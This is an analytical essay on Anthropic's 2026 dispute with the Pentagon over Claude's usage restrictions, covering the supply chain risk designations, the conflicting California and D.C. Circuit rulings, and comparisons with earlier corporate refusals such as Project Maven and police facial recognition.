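Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat Claude as both essential and too risky to keep using.

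Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that allowed use for all lawful purposes, with some qualifications. On March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designations, and the Pentagon's chief information officer soon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. Michael was still negotiating on March 4, when he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

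### Two designations, two rulings

A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier's product from contracts. The Pentagon had never applied one to an American company before Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026). Hegseth issued two designations under different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to one of them. The courts reached opposite results.

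| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Bad motive | Needed | Not needed |
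| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and did not think a supplier becomes an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had changed its reasons. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access an installed model, the Pentagon argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and Lin noted that many other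 suppliers could also tamper with an update.

Lin also found procedural faults. The law requires the secretary to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, and Hegseth did not discuss any in his letters. Under the Pentagon's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead, while negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers, and she emphasised that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

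The 2018 law has broader wording. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, assumed that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" but held that a person can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not change the majority's view, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon could not be expected to use models "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

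Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law covers only deliberate subversion and deceit. On her reading, a supplier that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes is not a supply chain risk. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly summarises her as saying that Anthropic did fit the definition.) Frazier (2026) makes the related argument in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats.

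Both readings have some merit. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "adversary" in 2010, which suggests that it wanted a broader law. But the majority's reading is hard to limit. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them "manipulate" their products in this sense. The others are protected mostly because the secretary has not chosen to designate them.

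The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings are compatible on the two statutes, but they contradict each other on free speech. Katsas, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon never punished it for this, acting only when negotiations failed. Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the usage restrictions were not new either. She relied on a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

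Katsas's account explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but less well why Hegseth tried to forbid contractors to buy it for work unrelated to the military. That ban would have done nothing for the Pentagon's own systems. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing Hegseth's February order on contractors, and this may partly explain why the two courts saw such different cases.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

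### What the refusal cost and what it changed

Anthropic told Lin that, by its own forecasts, the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's temporary order in March prevented much of the damage, and the government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen. In early April the General Services Administration restored civilian agencies' access to Claude, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

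Lin's order did not cover the designation under the 2018 law. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that designation while the case continued, weighing the needs of an active military conflict against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". By July, Pentagon offices and large contractors were asking suppliers to certify that they did not use Claude, and Mayer Brown found that the requests differed even within one agency. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The government had acknowledged in the California case that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work, but a company with a large defence contract may not want to rely on the distinction between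 commercial and defence work.

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was deploying to find and fix security flaws, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model. A developer with an unusually good product apparently keeps some bargaining power even after a public break.

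It is harder to say whether the refusal protected anyone. The Pentagon had a new agreement within hours, but it was still moving classified work off Claude in September, so a full replacement took about seven months. During that time, the Pentagon would presumably have broken Claude's terms by using it for either of the two banned purposes. No public evidence shows that it wanted to do so then, or that it has since used another company's model for either purpose.

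The clearest benefit of the refusal was indirect. After the dispute drew public attention to OpenAI's contract, OpenAI added a ban on using purchased data to track Americans. But the rules also became less favorable to suppliers, as other companies accepted any-lawful-use terms in May and the White House issued its memorandum against supplier control in June.

### Earlier refusals

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out vehicles, people and buildings in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, and a week after the announcement it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

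Google's withdrawal from Maven delayed the Pentagon little, because Google worked until the contract ended and other contractors were already involved. Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir had taken over Google's part. An American military official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets for the February 2024 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The protest may have had some influence on the Pentagon, which adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, partly to reassure engineers. Google itself dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and signed a new Pentagon agreement that July.

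In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies stepped back from facial recognition within days of each other. IBM stopped offering general-purpose systems. Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition service for a year, to give Congress time to pass rules, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not do so until Congress passed a law grounded in human rights.

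None of the three was a major supplier to the police. Police already relied on specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, so most departments had nothing to replace. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on its system. Congress never passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft had asked for. In June 2020, Boston banned its own agencies from using the technology. Portland, Oregon, followed in September, and Maine passed a state law in 2021, but local campaigners had been working on such rules since before the companies spoke up.

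A lawsuit led to a more specific limit on police use of facial recognition. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match by a system that none of the three companies had made. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a match alone.

Project Nimbus is a different case because Israel prepared for a refusal. In 2021 Google and Amazon won this contract, worth about $1.2 billion, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. In October 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported, from leaked Israeli documents, that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Microsoft's bid for the contract suffered, according to The Guardian's sources, because the company rejected some of Israel's demands.

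Google has said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service. Their agreement would mean little if Google has given up its power to act on a breach. Under the reported terms, Unit 8200's planned move to Amazon would have taken it from a supplier that could cut off its service to one that had promised not to.

| Case | Did a rival fill the gap? | How long did it take? | Did the rules change? |
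|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven | Yes, mainly Palantir | Months at most | The Pentagon adopted ethical principles; Google later dropped its own pledge |
| Facial recognition for police | Rivals already supplied most departments | Almost no time | No federal law; bans or limits in some cities and states |
| Microsoft's bid for Nimbus | Yes, Google and Amazon | No time | The winners reportedly gave up the power to restrict Israel's use |
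| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Yes, OpenAI and others | Hours for a contract, about seven months for classified systems | OpenAI tightened its terms; the White House limited suppliers' control |

### "Someone else will sell it"

These cases seem to support the replacement argument. If another developer would supply the same analysis, the police can still use it to arrest people on the ministry's list, so refusing leaves those people no better off. It might even leave them worse off, because a developer that worries about misuse is more likely than its rivals to measure its model's errors and review prompts. If it withdraws, a less careful company may get the work, and the police may detain more passers-by.

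The argument is strongest where several companies sell equally good products and the customer can switch quickly, as American police could in 2020. It is weaker for a large organisation that has built its systems around one model. The ministry's analysts would have to get a new contract, connect the new model to their records and find out where it fails. If they profile 2,000 people a week and need six weeks to switch, the refusal delays 12,000 profiles. The ministry still has its phone records and could work through the backlog later, so some of the harm is only postponed. But the demonstrations in the example lasted a month, and a list that arrives after they end is less useful for breaking them up. The delay also gives journalists and judges time to find out what the ministry is planning.

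A refusal can also influence what other suppliers accept. The best recent example is OpenAI's added ban on surveillance, though OpenAI was responding to its own users and staff as well as to Anthropic's stand. An unsuccessful refusal can discourage other suppliers from refusing. The companies that signed in May had seen what happened to Anthropic, and may have concluded that they would be treated the same way if they refused.

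A government can easily replace one company that refuses to supply it, but it struggles to replace a whole industry. The best evidence comes from execution drugs in the United States. Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it in 2011, and the European Union restricted exports of such drugs later that year. In 2016 Pfizer blocked sales for executions, which ended the last open-market supply of approved drugs. Some states bought from small pharmacies and passed laws to keep their suppliers secret, and Alabama began to use nitrogen gas in 2024. Other states had to delay executions. Ohio's last was in July 2018, and its governor has since postponed many others because the state could not get the drugs.

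So collective refusal can delay a government for years, but in that case it required nearly every manufacturer to refuse, as well as an export law. Frontier developers are far from refusing collectively. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but in a personal capacity, and both companies sell to the Pentagon. An agency could also use an open-weight model instead.

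Some people would refuse even if they knew that refusing would change nothing. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a keener chemist will take the job. Williams objected to moral theories that imply George should obviously accept, because they leave out the difference between what George does and what other people do. The law on complicity makes a similar distinction.

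This is a good reason for a developer not to rank protesters, particularly when its own computers would do the ranking, but it isn't evidence that refusing makes anyone safer. A company that refuses for this reason should say so and not advertise its refusal as protection for the public.

### What the rulings mean for leverage

Human rights due diligence relies on leverage, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes leverage riskier to use with American agencies. Anthropic's conditions were the main reason for its designation, but the Pentagon also listed the company's question to Palantir as a reason, and asking what a customer did with a product is about the mildest form of due diligence.

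The ruling also gives developers a reason to either accept every lawful use or not supply the Pentagon at all. Companies that accept every lawful use are safe from designation, and those that never supply the Pentagon probably are too, since they have no product in its systems to manipulate. The risk falls on companies that supply a model with limits and keep those limits when the customer wants more. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation. OpenAI's filters could create the same risk because they too can deny a function, although the Pentagon's agreement to them would make a designation harder to justify.

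Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, would regard much of this as healthy. But the Pentagon could have removed Anthropic's leverage by buying from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The Pentagon answered that ordinary purchasing decisions would not keep Claude out of its contractors' products. That is a fair concern for software inside a weapon or an intelligence system. Lin thought existing rules on subcontractors could address it, and found nothing in the Pentagon's records explaining why they would not.

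The uncertainty also affects suppliers outside AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that can make a supplier a risk and leaves contractors unsure how the law applies to them. The heads of civilian agencies have the same power under the 2018 law. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, could try to use it against a developer that objected to how immigration officers used its model.

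Developers can partly adapt by investigating an agency before they sign a contract. They can also write a right to ask questions into the contract, so that a query after a controversial operation looks routine. A short contract that expires may also be safer than a long one with a right to suspend service, though no court has considered this.

The ruling does not apply to the interior ministry or to a city police force. A developer can still set conditions for these customers and suspend their service unless they have negotiated terms like those reported for Nimbus. If the full D.C. Circuit sides with Henderson, American agencies will be closer to the position of these customers. They could still drop a supplier over the limits it sets, but they would need evidence of something like sabotage to shut it out of their contractors' products too.

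### What evidence would settle the question

The Pentagon's switch away from Claude is a natural experiment. An inspector general with access to the logs could check whether and when any office began using a replacement model for something Anthropic's terms had banned. If several offices did so within weeks of the switch, the replacement argument would hold in this case, apart from the delay. If none did, the banned uses may have been hypothetical, or the dispute may have made officials cautious. Emails and planning documents from early 2026 could help distinguish these explanations.

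Another test would be to compare the July 2025 contracts with those of May 2026 to see whether other developers asked for stronger limits after Anthropic's refusal or gave up limits they used to have.

Developers hold the best evidence of what police forces and foreign ministries do after a refusal. They know which agencies they turned down and for what, and they could check a year later whether each agency bought a rival product, built its own or dropped the project. If most agencies bought elsewhere within weeks, developers would do more good by selling with strict safeguards than by refusing, at least where those safeguards work. If many agencies dropped their projects, refusal would be one of the few tools that protect people before the harm happens. The known cases can't show which outcome is more common, because a project that an agency quietly drops after a refusal rarely makes the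 news.
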